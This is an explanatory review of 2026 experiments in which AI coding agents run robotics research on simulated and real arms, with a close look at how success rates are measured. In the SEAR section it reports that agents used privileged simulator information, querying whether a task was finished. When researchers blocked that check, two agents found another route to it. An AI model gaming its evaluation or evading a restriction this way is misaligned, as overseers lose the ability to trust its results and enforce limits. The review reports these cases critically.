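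*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested live control on physical robot arms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, including assembling parts, flipping dice and throwing an object at a target. On average, a successful attempt to assemble four pairs of parts took 37 minutes and cost $16.62 in model use. Notes from earlier attempts cut the time needed to build a pyramid of blocks by 18%.

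These systems still provide indirect evidence about research, because their agents write code to measure objects, work out why a grasp missed and try something else, which are abilities a research agent also needs.

### What the simulation results leave open

Jia and colleagues also tested whether programs that work in simulation carry over to a real arm. They adapted ASPIRE to their robot, had GPT-6 Astra develop programs in simulation and refine them on the arm, and then froze the programs.

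| Task | ASPIRE in simulation | ASPIRE on the real arm | Live control on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs of parts | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Jia and colleagues suggest that the fixed programs couldn't adjust to new object positions or unexpected results. They were testing a rival method they had adapted themselves, and they ran few trials, but the drop is very large.

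Simpler tasks can transfer much better. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model in simulation to write programs for lifting and stacking cubes. Its programs succeeded in 84% of lifting trials and 76% of stacking trials on a real arm. The programs could call the same vision and movement functions in both settings, so the model didn't have to learn to interpret real camera images itself.

Most of these experiments share that dependence on ready-made tools. Even the "low-level" functions in CaP-X include a trained segmentation network and a grasp planner, and RHO and ASPIRE use similar tools. The agents in Merler and colleagues' study received the exact position of every object, so they needed no vision. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that when a task needs sensing or control beyond the supplied functions, the agent must find an inefficient workaround or rely on people to add what is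 missing.

OpenRUA is a partial exception because its agent usually wrote its own code to locate objects from depth images, though the images were simulated. None of these experiments had an agent improve the segmentation network or the grasp planner itself.

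## Experiments in which agents run the research loop on physical robots

An agent that experiments on a real robot has to handle the resets and success checks that a simulator does automatically. In their survey of self-improving robots, *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that real outcomes vary between attempts, so testing a change takes repeated trials. A bad trial can also break the hardware or injure someone nearby.

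To let agents work under these conditions, researchers mainly either automate the test bench so that an agent can run repeated trials by itself, or have the agent practise in simulation and use the robot sparingly.

### How ENPIRE automates the bench

ENPIRE, released in June 2026 by researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, takes the first route. It is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, limits and feedback. People take part mainly in the first of the work's two stages. In that stage, coding agents write safety limits, a verifier and a reset routine for each task, and people assess the results.

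If an arm leaves the region that the safety limits allow, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. A cap on gripper force also makes a misaligned push stall instead of damaging the parts.

To create a verifier, a person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specifies how accurate and fast the code must be. The agent then experiments until its code sorts the recordings correctly. Its verifier for pin insertion combines the pin's alignment in the camera image, the gripper's height and the estimated contact force. For threading a zip tie, a single camera could give false positives, so the code checks from two angles that the strap passes through the head, which takes under 150 milliseconds.

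The agent could not train on the recordings used to score the zip-tie verifier or change how the score was calculated, but it could study the cases the verifier got wrong. The recordings were therefore not a fully held-out test, and the verifier may be somewhat less accurate on new attempts. Any errors matter a great deal because the verifier's output guides all the later research.

The reset routine is often itself a robotics problem. When the robot's task is to plug a graphics card into a motherboard, the routine has to find the card and slot, grip the card, check the motor torque for signs of slipping, pull the card out and carry it to a parking position.

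Once this code is finished, the agents can use it but not edit it, like the locked scoring file in Karpathy's autoresearch.

### The unattended stage

Xiao and colleagues built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, several cameras, a workstation with one graphics chip, and its own coding agent. They told the agents to succeed in 50 attempts in a row, try different kinds of algorithms, and monitor the other agents' work. The agents had unrestricted internet access and did not need a person to approve each command. They shared code through Git, a version-control tool, so an agent could copy a promising change from another station.

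The researchers compared Codex running GPT-5.5, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and a third coding agent, Kimi Code, running Kimi K2.6. The main tasks were:

- Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle without gripping it
- putting pins into 4 mm holes
- inserting a graphics card
- cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors

For Push-T, all three agents wrote ordinary control programs that solved the task in simulation. Claude Code and Codex reached a 95% success rate in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to friction, robot dynamics and object movements that vary between trials and between machines. This variation also makes research harder, because chance can affect which changes an agent keeps.

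For pin insertion, the agents trained neural networks using behaviour cloning, several forms of reinforcement learning and combinations of the two, and adjusted settings such as the number of examples per training step. They then wrote a summary of what had worked. New agents that received this summary, but none of the earlier data or trained networks, reached a high success rate on the graphics-card task.

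Smaller comparisons used an easier version of Push-T on the real robot. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved it fastest. Opus 4.7 did worse inside Codex than inside Claude Code, which shows that the harness can matter as well as the model. Direct access to camera images helped, but an agent with no images beat one that had to query a separate vision model about them, because the repeated queries slowed the second agent down.

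### What the 99% figure counts

The project's best-known result is a 99% success rate on difficult physical tasks. Xiao and colleagues label it "pass@8" on their project page, meaning that the robot gets up to eight tries to complete the task. If each try were independent and succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − p)⁸

This reaches 99% when p is only about 44%. The real tries were not independent, because the robot could react to its previous failure, so 44% is not an estimate of its success rate on a single try. It does show that the success rate with retries can be much higher than the rate on a single try. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of what makes a robot reliable, which is reasonable for a pin that can be tried again but less reasonable for a part that breaks on the first bad push.

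The starting position also affects what a success rate measures. Some reset routines put the robot right at the start of the hardest phase. In pin insertion, the reset code picks up a pin and holds it above the hole before the attempt begins. This saves robot time during practice by skipping the easy parts, but the resulting success rate doesn't include finding and grasping the pin.

Even the target of 50 successes in a row is less strict than it sounds. A policy that succeeds 98% of the time has a 36% chance of passing any one set of 50 trials, and an agent can repeat the test until the policy passes.

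### One robot compared with eight

Xiao and colleagues also measured how long the research took with different numbers of stations.

| Task | One station | Eight stations | Speed-up | Total station time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, to the maximum score | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | About 2.5 times | From 5 to 16 hours |
| Pin insertion, to near-perfect success | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | At least 2.2 times | From over 1.5 to about 5.3 hours |

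This is direct evidence that agents can research a single task faster when they have more robots. But eight times the hardware made the work only a little over twice as fast, which suggests that a large part of it could not be split among stations. Each extra robot also came with an extra agent, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two helped. The times don't include the human-guided first stage.

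The robots also spent less of their time moving as the fleet grew. A robot sits idle while its agent reads logs, writes code or waits for the language model to respond, and agents in larger teams spent more time summarising each other's work. Graphics-chip use went up, and token use per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. The total tokens needed to reach a successful policy grew much faster than the research time fell, so a laboratory with a fleet like this could get results sooner but would spend more money on each one.

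### How few of the ideas helped

The Xiao and colleagues project page includes a map of one team's work on pin insertion, with 86 numbered ideas over roughly three hours. It gives a gain in success rate for only five of them:

| Idea | Gain in team average |
|---|---|
| Keep the policy close to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning | 10.8 points |
| Mix demonstrations into online reinforcement learning | 3.8 points |
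| Correct for errors in the arm's controller | 1.3 points |
| Halve the number of examples per training step | 0.9 points |
| Adjust how strongly the policy is held to the demonstrations | 0.4 points |

One of the five ideas accounts for well over half of the labelled gains. All five are standard techniques or adjustments to settings, so the agents contributed by finding, in an afternoon, a combination that worked on this robot. That is useful engineering, but weaker evidence that agents can invent new methods.

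Another version of the chart on the same page has an extra step of 12.5 points, labelled "re-evaluate". This is larger than any of the five labelled gains, and Xiao and colleagues neither connect it to a numbered idea nor explain it. The label suggests that an existing policy was tested again and got a better result. The chart tracks the average of the agents' best success rates, so a lucky retest would raise the line and an unlucky one would leave it unchanged. The size of the step may also matter, because if the team had eight agents, the average would rise by exactly 12.5 points when one agent's score went from 0% to 100%. Either way, the largest step on the chart may have come from measurement rather than from a better method.

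ENPIRE also did not compare its agents with agents that made as many attempts without learning from them. The SEAR experiment later used this control on hardware.

### SimEX: ten minutes on the robot

ENPIRE needs hours of robot time and a bench that can reset itself. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) aims to use as little robot time as possible. The programs that Jia and colleagues developed mostly in simulation had often failed on a real arm. Hu and colleagues expect such failures and use each one to correct the simulator.

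A coding agent first builds a rough simulation from a photograph of the workspace and a description of the objects. It then develops a toolbox of two files, one with code for seeing and moving, and one with notes on how to use that code and where it fails. The agent invents its own practice tasks, such as moving a heavier object or starting from a different position, and writes a success test for each. When it finds a weakness, it builds about ten tasks around that weakness and revises the toolbox until it improves. It also repeats some earlier tasks to make sure they still work. Four copies of this search run side by side, and each can read about another's ideas but not copy its code.

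The agent then gets five trials on the real robot, which take about ten minutes in total. After each one:

1. The system replays the same program in simulation.
2. If the simulated result differs from the real one in a way that matters, the agent corrects the simulator.
3. The agent proposes several explanations for what could be better, and writes four candidate repairs.
4. It tests the repairs in simulation, then decides which one, if any, to use in the next real trial.

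The toolbox does not change after the fifth trial. For each new attempt, a language model takes about 30 seconds to write a program that uses the toolbox, and the program then runs without the model.

Hu and colleagues tested SimEX on a two-armed robot with three tasks: putting four plates into a bin, folding a towel in half, and showing the barcodes of two objects to a scanner before putting the objects away. SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, compared with 3 for the best alternative.

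| Method | Plates | Towel | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimEX | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ENPIRE-style practice on the robot only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ASPIRE-style skill library | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Practice in simulation only | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Program written in one attempt | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The ENPIRE-style version was the researchers' own adaptation. It wrote control programs and, like every method that practised on the robot, had only five real trials, far less practice than ENPIRE was designed for. The result is strong evidence that simulation helps when robot time is scarce, but it doesn't show that SimEX would beat ENPIRE if both had several hours on a robot.

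To find out which parts of SimEX mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. This needed far too many trials for a real robot, so a second simulator with different physics stood in for it. These are the average success rates on seven barcode tasks:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full SimEX | 85% |
| One candidate repair at a time instead of four | 78% |
| Repairs without stated explanations | 72% |
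| No repetition of earlier practice tasks | 69% |
| One simulated search instead of four | 66% |
| Repairs without any simulator tests | 58% |
| Simulated practice on a fixed target only | 24% |

Broad practice mattered most. An agent that prepared in simulation for a fixed target did badly, even though it went through the same repair process afterwards. The result of running one search instead of four is harder to interpret, because the single search may also have involved fewer attempts overall.

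Changing only the language model also improved SimEX's results on the same barcode tasks, from 67% with GPT-5.5 to 82% with GPT-6 Astra. This is what we would expect from cross-domain bootstrapping, although the comparison again used a simulator instead of a physical robot.

The ten minutes of robot time are only a small part of the total. On the barcode tasks, the four simulated searches averaged 5.4 hours of model thinking time each, and the repair stage took another 31 minutes. SimEX moves work from the robot to computers, which can run many searches at once. That helps a lot if robot time is the bottleneck, but Hu and colleagues did not compare the total time with the time an engineer would need.

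### PyRUA-REAL: days of practice on real arms

In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) returned to long periods of practice on hardware. Their system has a researcher agent that chooses an approach and sets the goal of each experiment, and an engineer agent that writes the code, runs trials on a pair of robot arms and diagnoses failures. Both can use a growing store of facts, past attempts and working code. The agents had to work out the camera calibration and received no ready-made controllers for the tasks.

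The agents produced programs that run without a language model for seven of eight tasks, including stacking five blocks, folding a towel and playing tic-tac-toe. The time to the first success ranged from 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for Push-T. After ten days, the agents still had no program that could do the eighth task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, without a language model. The program failed all four attempts when it ran alone, but succeeded in 10 of 17 when GPT-6 Astra made decisions between the programmed movements.

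The paper's main result is an average success rate of 91.1% across the eight tasks. This average pools attempts made during development, while the agents were still changing the code, so it doesn't measure how often the finished programs succeed. It also seems to leave out many early failures, since one task took 45 hours to work at all but still shows a success rate above 90%. The figure must include attempts in which a language model was helping, because the average could not have been higher than 87.5% if the Ethernet task had counted as zero.

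The records of how individual programs changed are more informative. Over successive versions, the time to build and dismantle a stack of five blocks fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and the success rate over the full cycle rose from 88.7% to 98.7%. A program that puts eight disks on a peg in order of size first became more reliable but slower, taking 1,402 seconds per cycle, and later versions cut that to 793 seconds. The tic-tac-toe program went from 50% to 100% success in one revision, then got worse before it recovered.

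Some of the failures were measurement errors. In tic-tac-toe, the verifier rejected a correctly placed ring because it detected two touching rings as one, and it reported that the piece was 80.6 mm out of place. The agent opened the camera image, counted the rings and repaired the detector, which then measured an error of 5.7 mm on the same image, within the 25 mm limit. If the agent had accepted the verifier's original result, it might have spent hours correcting a movement that was already fine.

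Wang and colleagues also tried a third agent that had to approve each program before it ran on the robot. The typical wait between one trial's result and the start of the next was 16.9 minutes with this reviewer and 3.4 minutes without it. During 45 hours with the reviewer, the robot never got a disk onto the peg. After the researchers removed the reviewer, the robot did so within 2.8 hours of its first grasp test. The reviewer may not explain all of this difference, because the later trials could build on what the agents had already learned. Still, it clearly delayed the trials, and any check before each physical trial would have to be useful enough to justify such a delay.

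The paper also reports a success rate of 84.4% on the 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 22.48% on the same tasks when it steered the robot directly. However, the detailed results are inconsistent. For tasks that require precision, the text gives 74% and the results table gives 91.5%.

Wang and colleagues describe their work as "recursive self-improvement". The term can mean that a robot's programs get better through practice, or that the process that improves them also gets better, so that each round of research achieves more than the last. Zhou and colleagues use the term only in the second sense, and they require evidence that the updated process beats the old one from the same starting point and with the same budget. Their October 2026 survey found no robot system that met this standard.

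PyRUA-REAL, which came out the following month, did not run that test either. Its closest experiment compared agents on eight new tasks. Agents with a library of skills from earlier tasks reached 40% success, while agents without it reached 21.3%. The library made later work more productive, but it did not help on three of the eight tasks or change how the agents did research. So far, the clearest improvements in the research process have come from outside robotics, when developers switched to a better language model.

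### RoboBuilder: agents that design the robot

The robot's design was fixed in all of these studies, but in *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) the agents designed the machine as well. The agents chose from 132 types of part, most of them compatible with toy building bricks, along with motors and one part of their own design for 3D printing. They also wrote a program that turned the motors on and off at set times. The robots had to get across ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty.

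The agents tested their designs in simulation, and people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the ones that passed. In the first round, the simulator was based on published data about the parts, and none of the 15 designs that passed crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of place.

Claude Opus 5.5 then worked on the simulator. It asked for simple bench tests, which people carried out. One test showed that a friction pin held less than a fifth of the load assumed in the simulator. Claude also compared videos of real runs with simulated ones and added missing effects, such as joints that peel apart under strain. The new simulator correctly predicted the outcomes of nine of the ten filmed runs set aside for checking.

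Four coding agents then designed robots with this simulator. With the option of a printed part, they passed 98% of the easiest tasks in simulation, 70% of the middle ones and 48% of the hardest. An automatic search with the same number of simulations passed none. Of the designs that passed in simulation, 66% crossed the real course in at least one of up to three tries. This rate fell from 77% at the easiest level to 42% at the hardest, so the simulator was least reliable on the hardest tasks, where the designs had little margin for error.

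When a design failed at one of the first two levels, its agent received the video and could change both the simulator and the robot. In one case, spoked wheels climbed over a row of bumps in simulation but spun uselessly against them in reality. The agent lowered the friction in the simulator until the simulated wheels also failed, then designed a slower, leg-like wheel that got across. This process fixed 13 of 18 failures and raised the share of designs that worked from 73% to 93%.

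That increase probably overstates the value of the videos. Only the robots that failed got a second attempt, so the total could only go up. Some had also failed because of how people assembled them, and rebuilding those might have been enough. Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of the corrected simulator from that of the redesign.

The agents did much worse when asked for one robot that could cross all ten of the easiest obstacles. The best of their four designs crossed six in reality. A robot needs a narrow body for the bridge, a long reach for the wall and a light frame for the rope, and no agent found a way to combine them. The strongest agent, Opus 5.5, passed with its first idea in more than half of its runs and tried the fewest ideas before passing. Nehme and colleagues think the model's existing engineering knowledge matters more than how widely it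 explores, so progress in language models could carry over into robotics in this way too.

The project also shows how far physical work can lag behind design. The agents ran 16,427 simulations, about 120 for every robot that people built. A typical successful design had 114 pieces and would take about 80 minutes to assemble by hand. Faster design would help very little here unless assembly were also automated.

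### What people still did

None of these projects ran without people, but the work they did differed a lot.

| Study | Preparation | During the research |
|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Built the stations, supplied vision and planning tools and basic training code, recorded example attempts, assessed the resets and verifiers | Operated the robot fleet; the agents chose the experiments and ran them without supervision |
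| SimEX | Supplied a photograph and description of the workspace, a library of 3D shapes and basic robot controls | Put the objects back after each real trial |
| PyRUA-REAL | Set each task's goal and the range of conditions to cover | Suggested a vision model that the agent had overlooked, sorted out a false contact signal, reviewed some steps of the Ethernet task |
| RoboBuilder | Made the courses and design rules, did the bench tests that the agent requested | Built 135 robots, ran and filmed them, and judged whether they had succeeded |

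People helped the agent only occasionally in PyRUA-REAL, but some of their help changed the result. In one simulated task, the agent kept refining a poor method of recognising objects until a person suggested a better one. When no one was available during the disk task, the agent found on its own that it could push hard-to-grasp disks somewhere easier to reach, and it later did the same in tic-tac-toe. Wang and colleagues recommend that reports of autonomous improvement record exactly what people contributed.

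Only RoboBuilder estimates the total human work, at 240 hours of assembly, repair and testing. The lack of a total matters most for ENPIRE, where people work mainly at the start. Xiao and colleagues describe this setup as a one-time effort shared across all stations. A factory that wants one skill on many robots could soon recover the time spent on it. A research laboratory that moves to a new task every few weeks would have to prepare and check a new reset routine and verifier each time, and how much engineering time ENPIRE saves there depends on how long that takes.

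## A controlled test of whether agents learn or only try more often

An agent's success rate can rise during practice even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose it has a 30% chance of writing a working program each time it starts from scratch. In three attempts, it has a 66% chance of writing at least one working program, so results will improve if only the best program is kept. Researchers call this resampling. An agent learns only if something it keeps from earlier attempts makes later ones more likely to succeed.

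When an agent's success rate rises with practice, it's hard to tell whether the agent learned or only tried more often. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent practise 11 simulated tasks with robot hands and write a program for each. In scenes the agent had never seen, the average success rate was 32% after two practice episodes and 97% after 32 episodes. Testing on unseen scenes guards against memorised answers, but the researchers didn't report a comparison between one long session and several short ones with the same total practice. Some scores also varied erratically. In separate sessions on an assembly task, the success rate was 0% after eight episodes, 96% after 16 and 72% after 32.

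In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in October 2026 to separate learning from trying more often. They found that none of 12 other systems had compared its agents with both restarts on an equal budget and agents that saved nothing between tasks. CaP-X and ASPIRE had compared using their skill libraries with having no library, but not with restarts. The researchers work at Luma AI, a start-up known for video-generation models. The company announced a robotics laboratory in June 2026, according to Capelouto (2026), in *Luma AI launching robotics lab anyone can use*.

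### How the experiment worked

Five language models worked on 330 simulated tasks, with two more models joining for tests on real robots. The simulated tasks came in five families:

- robosuite, with seven tasks such as lifting a cube or passing an object between two arms
- LIBERO, with 40 household tasks
- LIBERO-PRO, with 160 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks
- LIBERO-RIG, with 18 LIBERO tasks that each hide one hardware fault, such as a moved camera or worn gripper pads
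- RoboLab, with 105 tasks set in cluttered scenes, in a different simulator that takes different robot commands

In the main part of the experiment, an agent had one hour per task, or two on RoboLab, to write a control program that then ran without a language model. The agent could call a segmentation tool, the VLA π0.5 and functions for moving the arm. In some runs it also kept a library of code and written notes from one task to the next. Together, the runs took more than four years of agent time.

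Wang and colleagues list five ways a success rate can rise without the agent retaining anything useful, and they pair each with a control.

| What can raise the success rate | Control |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Compare one full session with the best of three fresh attempts at a third of the time each, and compare runs with and without a library |
| Familiar tasks | Test on starting positions the agent never saw, then on conditions further and further from its practice |
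| Privileged information that a real robot wouldn't have | Have a separate judge grade the finished program, using positions and scoring code that the agent can't reach |
| Luck | Repeat the whole run three times, including building the library |
| A larger budget | Give both sides of every comparison the same development time |

The judge used one set of starting positions to give the agent feedback and another for the final test. The researchers chose the best of three attempts by feedback score, then reported that program's test score. Choosing by test score would again have favored lucky attempts.

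The control for privileged information had gaps. Claude Opus 5 read files describing the simulated scene in 1,533 of its 1,743 RoboLab runs. The researchers allowed this, and it helped, but a real robot can't look up an object's exact shape before touching it. Programs could also ask the simulator whether the task was finished, and 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's RoboLab programs did. When the researchers tried to block that check in a pilot, two of the agents found another route to it within a single session. The budget control matched time but not computing, so one agent could use far more tokens than another.

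### One model's gain, split in two

The comparisons fit together in one equation:

library run − best of three = (no-library run − best of three) + (library run − no-library run)

The first bracket is the gain from one long session over three short ones, and the second is the gain from the library. Kimi K3 shows how this works. On RoboLab, it scored 6.4% with the best of three 40-minute attempts, 30.1% with one two-hour session and no library, and 51.9% with a library:

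51.9 − 6.4 = (30.1 − 6.4) + (51.9 − 30.1)

45.5 = 23.7 + 21.8

About half of the 45.5-point gain (23.7 points) came from the longer session, and the other half came from the library. Kimi K3 handed in a program in only 10% of its 40-minute attempts, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions. The researchers didn't tell agents the time limit on RoboLab, so much of the 23.7 points may come from attempts that ended before the agent had written anything down. The library held what the agent had saved from 207 earlier tasks, with up to an hour of practice on each, and the comparison doesn't count that time as part of the budget.

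### When one long session wins

On RoboLab, the better choice depended on how soon a model got its first success.

| Model | Median time to first success, in runs that had one | Best of three 40-minute attempts | One two-hour session | Two-hour session with a library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 minutes | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36 minutes | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |
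| Claude Opus 5 | 58 minutes | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59 minutes | 14.8% | 23.1% | 30.7% (first 58 tasks only) |
| Kimi K3 | 88 minutes | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |

Many runs never succeeded. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash did succeed, the first success usually came within 40 minutes, so restarting helped them slightly. The other three models usually needed more time than a short attempt allowed. The biggest difference was on LIBERO-RIG, where Opus 5's median time to a first success was 28 minutes. It scored 96.7% in one-hour sessions and 30.6% with the best of three 20-minute attempts.

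The rule is only approximate, since GPT-5.6 Sol typically solved a LIBERO-RIG task after 11 minutes but still gained five points from the longer session. The times are also rough, because in these sessions the judge graded unsubmitted work only once every 15 minutes.

A similar pattern appears when agents do research on language models. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents designed training data to improve a model's score on a mathematics test. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then reached 55%, while Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra did best on its first attempt. Agents can also repeat the same mistake when they retry. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on sequences of linked tasks, most runs that needed retries still failed.

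Resampling still works well when there is money for it. Wang and colleagues took three two-hour sessions on RoboLab and kept the one with the best feedback score. That session scored 15 points higher than a typical single session, at three times the cost. The gain was larger than the library's for every model on RoboLab except Kimi K3. A study that ran several long sessions and reported only the best one could therefore show a large gain even if its agents learned nothing from one session to the next.

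### What a library adds

Averaged over every combination of model and task family, the library's effect depended on how well the model did without it:

| Success without a library | Average gain from the library | Number of model and family combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 0.9 points | 8 |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 points | 15 |
| Below 30% | 3.0 points | 2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a library helps most when a model succeeds sometimes but not reliably. A strong model has little room to improve, and a weak one writes little worth saving or doesn't reuse it. The evidence is good for strong models but thin for weak ones, where it rests on two models on RoboLab. Kimi K3 scored 30.1% there without a library, so moving the dividing line from 30% to 31% would put it in the lowest group, and its gain of 21.8 points would raise that group's average gain from 3 points to about 9. The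 middle group's average gain also depends on one extreme result, and would be 9.5 points without Gemini 3.6 Flash's gain of 46.6 points on LIBERO-RIG.

Work outside robotics supports the same overall pattern. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models saved skills for repairing software. A mid-strength model gained 19.3 points, while a weaker one gained 4.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. In a separate set of tasks, the weak model often failed to load a skill, or loaded it but stopped following it. The paper's main experiments test whether gains come from the model that writes the skills or the one that uses them, although Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that much apparent self-improvement is lucky resampling.

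To measure luck, Wang and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had failed completely in two runs without a library. The model had some success on 22.5% of them in a third run without a library, and on 32.5% in a run with one. Roughly two thirds of these apparent breakthroughs would therefore have happened without the library, which accounts for the remaining 10 or so percentage points. On tasks that the model had sometimes solved, the library's advantage over another rerun was about 8 points.

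Those points can come from specific code. In one RoboLab task, a robot had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, Kimi K3's program turned the gripper to match the banana's estimated orientation, and the fingers came down on top of the fruit in all ten tests. With a library, the program used a skill from an earlier banana task to find the ridge along the banana and pinch across it, and all ten tests succeeded.

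GPT-5.6 Sol's library was less useful. It mostly held recipes for locating objects, and the agent kept adjusting thresholds from old tasks after they had failed in a new scene. The researchers then gave it other models' libraries:

| Library given to GPT-5.6 Sol on RoboLab | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Its own | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3's | 55.7% |
| Opus 5's | 60.6% |

This is the clearest evidence in the study that saved experience can help, because only the library changed while the model, tasks and time stayed the same. The result differs from that of Lin and colleagues, who found that changing the model that wrote the skills altered the average gain by at most 3.1 points. However, the study used only one library from each donor, and Opus 5's three libraries may differ in quality.

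### A mistake that passed from session to session

SEAR did not require agents to recheck what they had saved, so errors could last as long as useful skills. The worst case came from a part of the experiment in which agents practised without instructions or a judge and had to make up their own tasks and write their own verifiers.

In its first session, one Opus 5 run wrote a verifier to decide whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It calibrated the verifier on 16 attempts, including three failures in which the object hadn't moved. The calibration set therefore had no examples of the robot moving an object to the wrong place, and the verifier later accepted many such attempts as successes.

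The verifier reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The program used the same result to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the verifier's result in its notes as a fact, and every later session started from it. This run scored 4.6% overall. Two other runs with the same set-up but without that verifier scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Those two differ by 8 points, so we can't say exactly how much the verifier lowered the score, but the records clearly show how it did so.

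Qin and colleagues note that, in general, a library that tests skills only when adding them will keep a flawed one until something revises it. Some systems do more checking at the start, using people (ENPIRE) or a second agent (ASPIRE). Wang and colleagues recommend letting an agent's own verifier decide when practice ends only if an independent check confirms its result.

Wrong explanations of failures are common in other kinds of agent too. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from failed attempts at tasks such as online shopping and simulated housework. They read the saved lessons and found that between a quarter and a half gave the wrong reason for the failure, depending on the model and task. Keeping only correct lessons helped the agents redo the tasks they had failed, but in four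 of five set-ups they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. Lessons from successful attempts carried over better to new tasks. This may be one reason SEAR's libraries helped as much as they did, since they drew on the best program from each finished task.

### How far practice carries

Wang and colleagues tested Opus 5's work on cases increasingly different from what it had practised. The table compares its control programs with VLAs that it trained in a separate part of the experiment.

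| Test | Control programs | VLAs |
|---|---|---|
| New starting positions for practised tasks | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| The same tasks with changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| New tasks in a different simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

The new tasks' distance from the old ones explains only part of the fall from 87.8% to 28.7%. For the new tasks, the agent practised without instructions or a judge, then wrote one final program after seeing the instruction. When Opus 5 could practise on RoboLab in the normal way, its programs reached 61.9% without a library and 68.0% with one. The low scores on new tasks show how little the agent could do without feedback, and are a poor measure of how useful its old skills were.

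Some of those skills did carry over to the other simulator. About half of Opus 5's RoboLab programs used code from the earlier families, as did two fifths of Kimi K3's. The reused code was mostly general routines for moving the arm and gripping things. Opus 5 had written a routine for pinching the rim of a bowl too wide for the gripper, and 66 later programs used it.

A test with one of Opus 5's runs shows why general routines matter. Researchers saved four versions of the agent's all-purpose program while it was exploring RoboLab, then tested each on the same 44 tasks. Success rose from 15.5% to 31.6% overall, and from 5.8% to 22.5% on tasks in 12 scenes the agent never explored. In those unexplored scenes, the last version averaged 52% on tasks that needed only routines that had already worked elsewhere, and 1% on tasks that needed a routine that had never worked, such as taking an object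 out of a container. The test covered a single run, with one fixed layout per task.

### Agents that train a VLA

In SEAR's auto-research mode, Opus 5 improved a neural network, π0.5, instead of writing the controller itself. It ran its control programs to collect successful demonstrations, trained π0.5 on them, tested the result and decided what to do next. It had as much time per task as in the code experiments, except on robosuite.

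| Task family | Control programs | VLA trained by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| RoboLab | 68.0% | 47.2% |
| robosuite | 97.1% | 61.0% |

On RoboLab, the main limit seems to have been data. Its simulator is slow, so the agent collected about 70 demonstrations an hour, compared with about 490 on LIBERO. RoboLab tasks with 1 to 49 successful demonstrations averaged 20.8% success, and those with 300 or more averaged 94%. Part of this gap arises because harder tasks also produce fewer successes to copy. But the gap was still large (40% against 94%) among tasks where the control program itself worked at least 90% of the time, though each group had only four or five tasks.

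The VLA did better than the program it learned from on only 15 of 305 tasks. It did worse on 126 and the same on 164. We would expect this from training on demonstrations alone, and it limits how much we can learn about automated research from this mode. The agent could choose which demonstrations to collect and repair the program that produced them, but it could not switch to a different learning method such as reinforcement learning.

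Within those limits, the agent did some useful debugging. In one session, it replayed the movement data it was about to train on and found that the arm travelled less than a third as far as it had in the original demonstration. The usual measure of training error had not revealed the fault. In 30 of the 40 sessions the researchers inspected, though, the agent never looked at an attempt by the VLA it was training.

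VLAs and control programs also fail in different ways. When the researchers moved the main camera, success fell to 9% for the programs and 69% for the VLAs. A control program uses an assumed camera position and angle to convert a position in the image into a position on the table. If a camera one metre away turns by 5 degrees and the program isn't updated, it places every object about 9 cm from its real position, far enough for most grasps to miss. No language model is running by then to detect the error. A VLA learns to act directly from the images, so the same change makes it less accurate but doesn't necessarily make it fail.

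The programs did much better under the seven kinds of fault that left the main camera in place. They succeeded 90% of the time because they located the object again before each movement and corrected as they went. An average over all the faults would hide this difference, which matters to anyone deciding which kind of policy an agent should build.

### Ten successes in a row on a real robot

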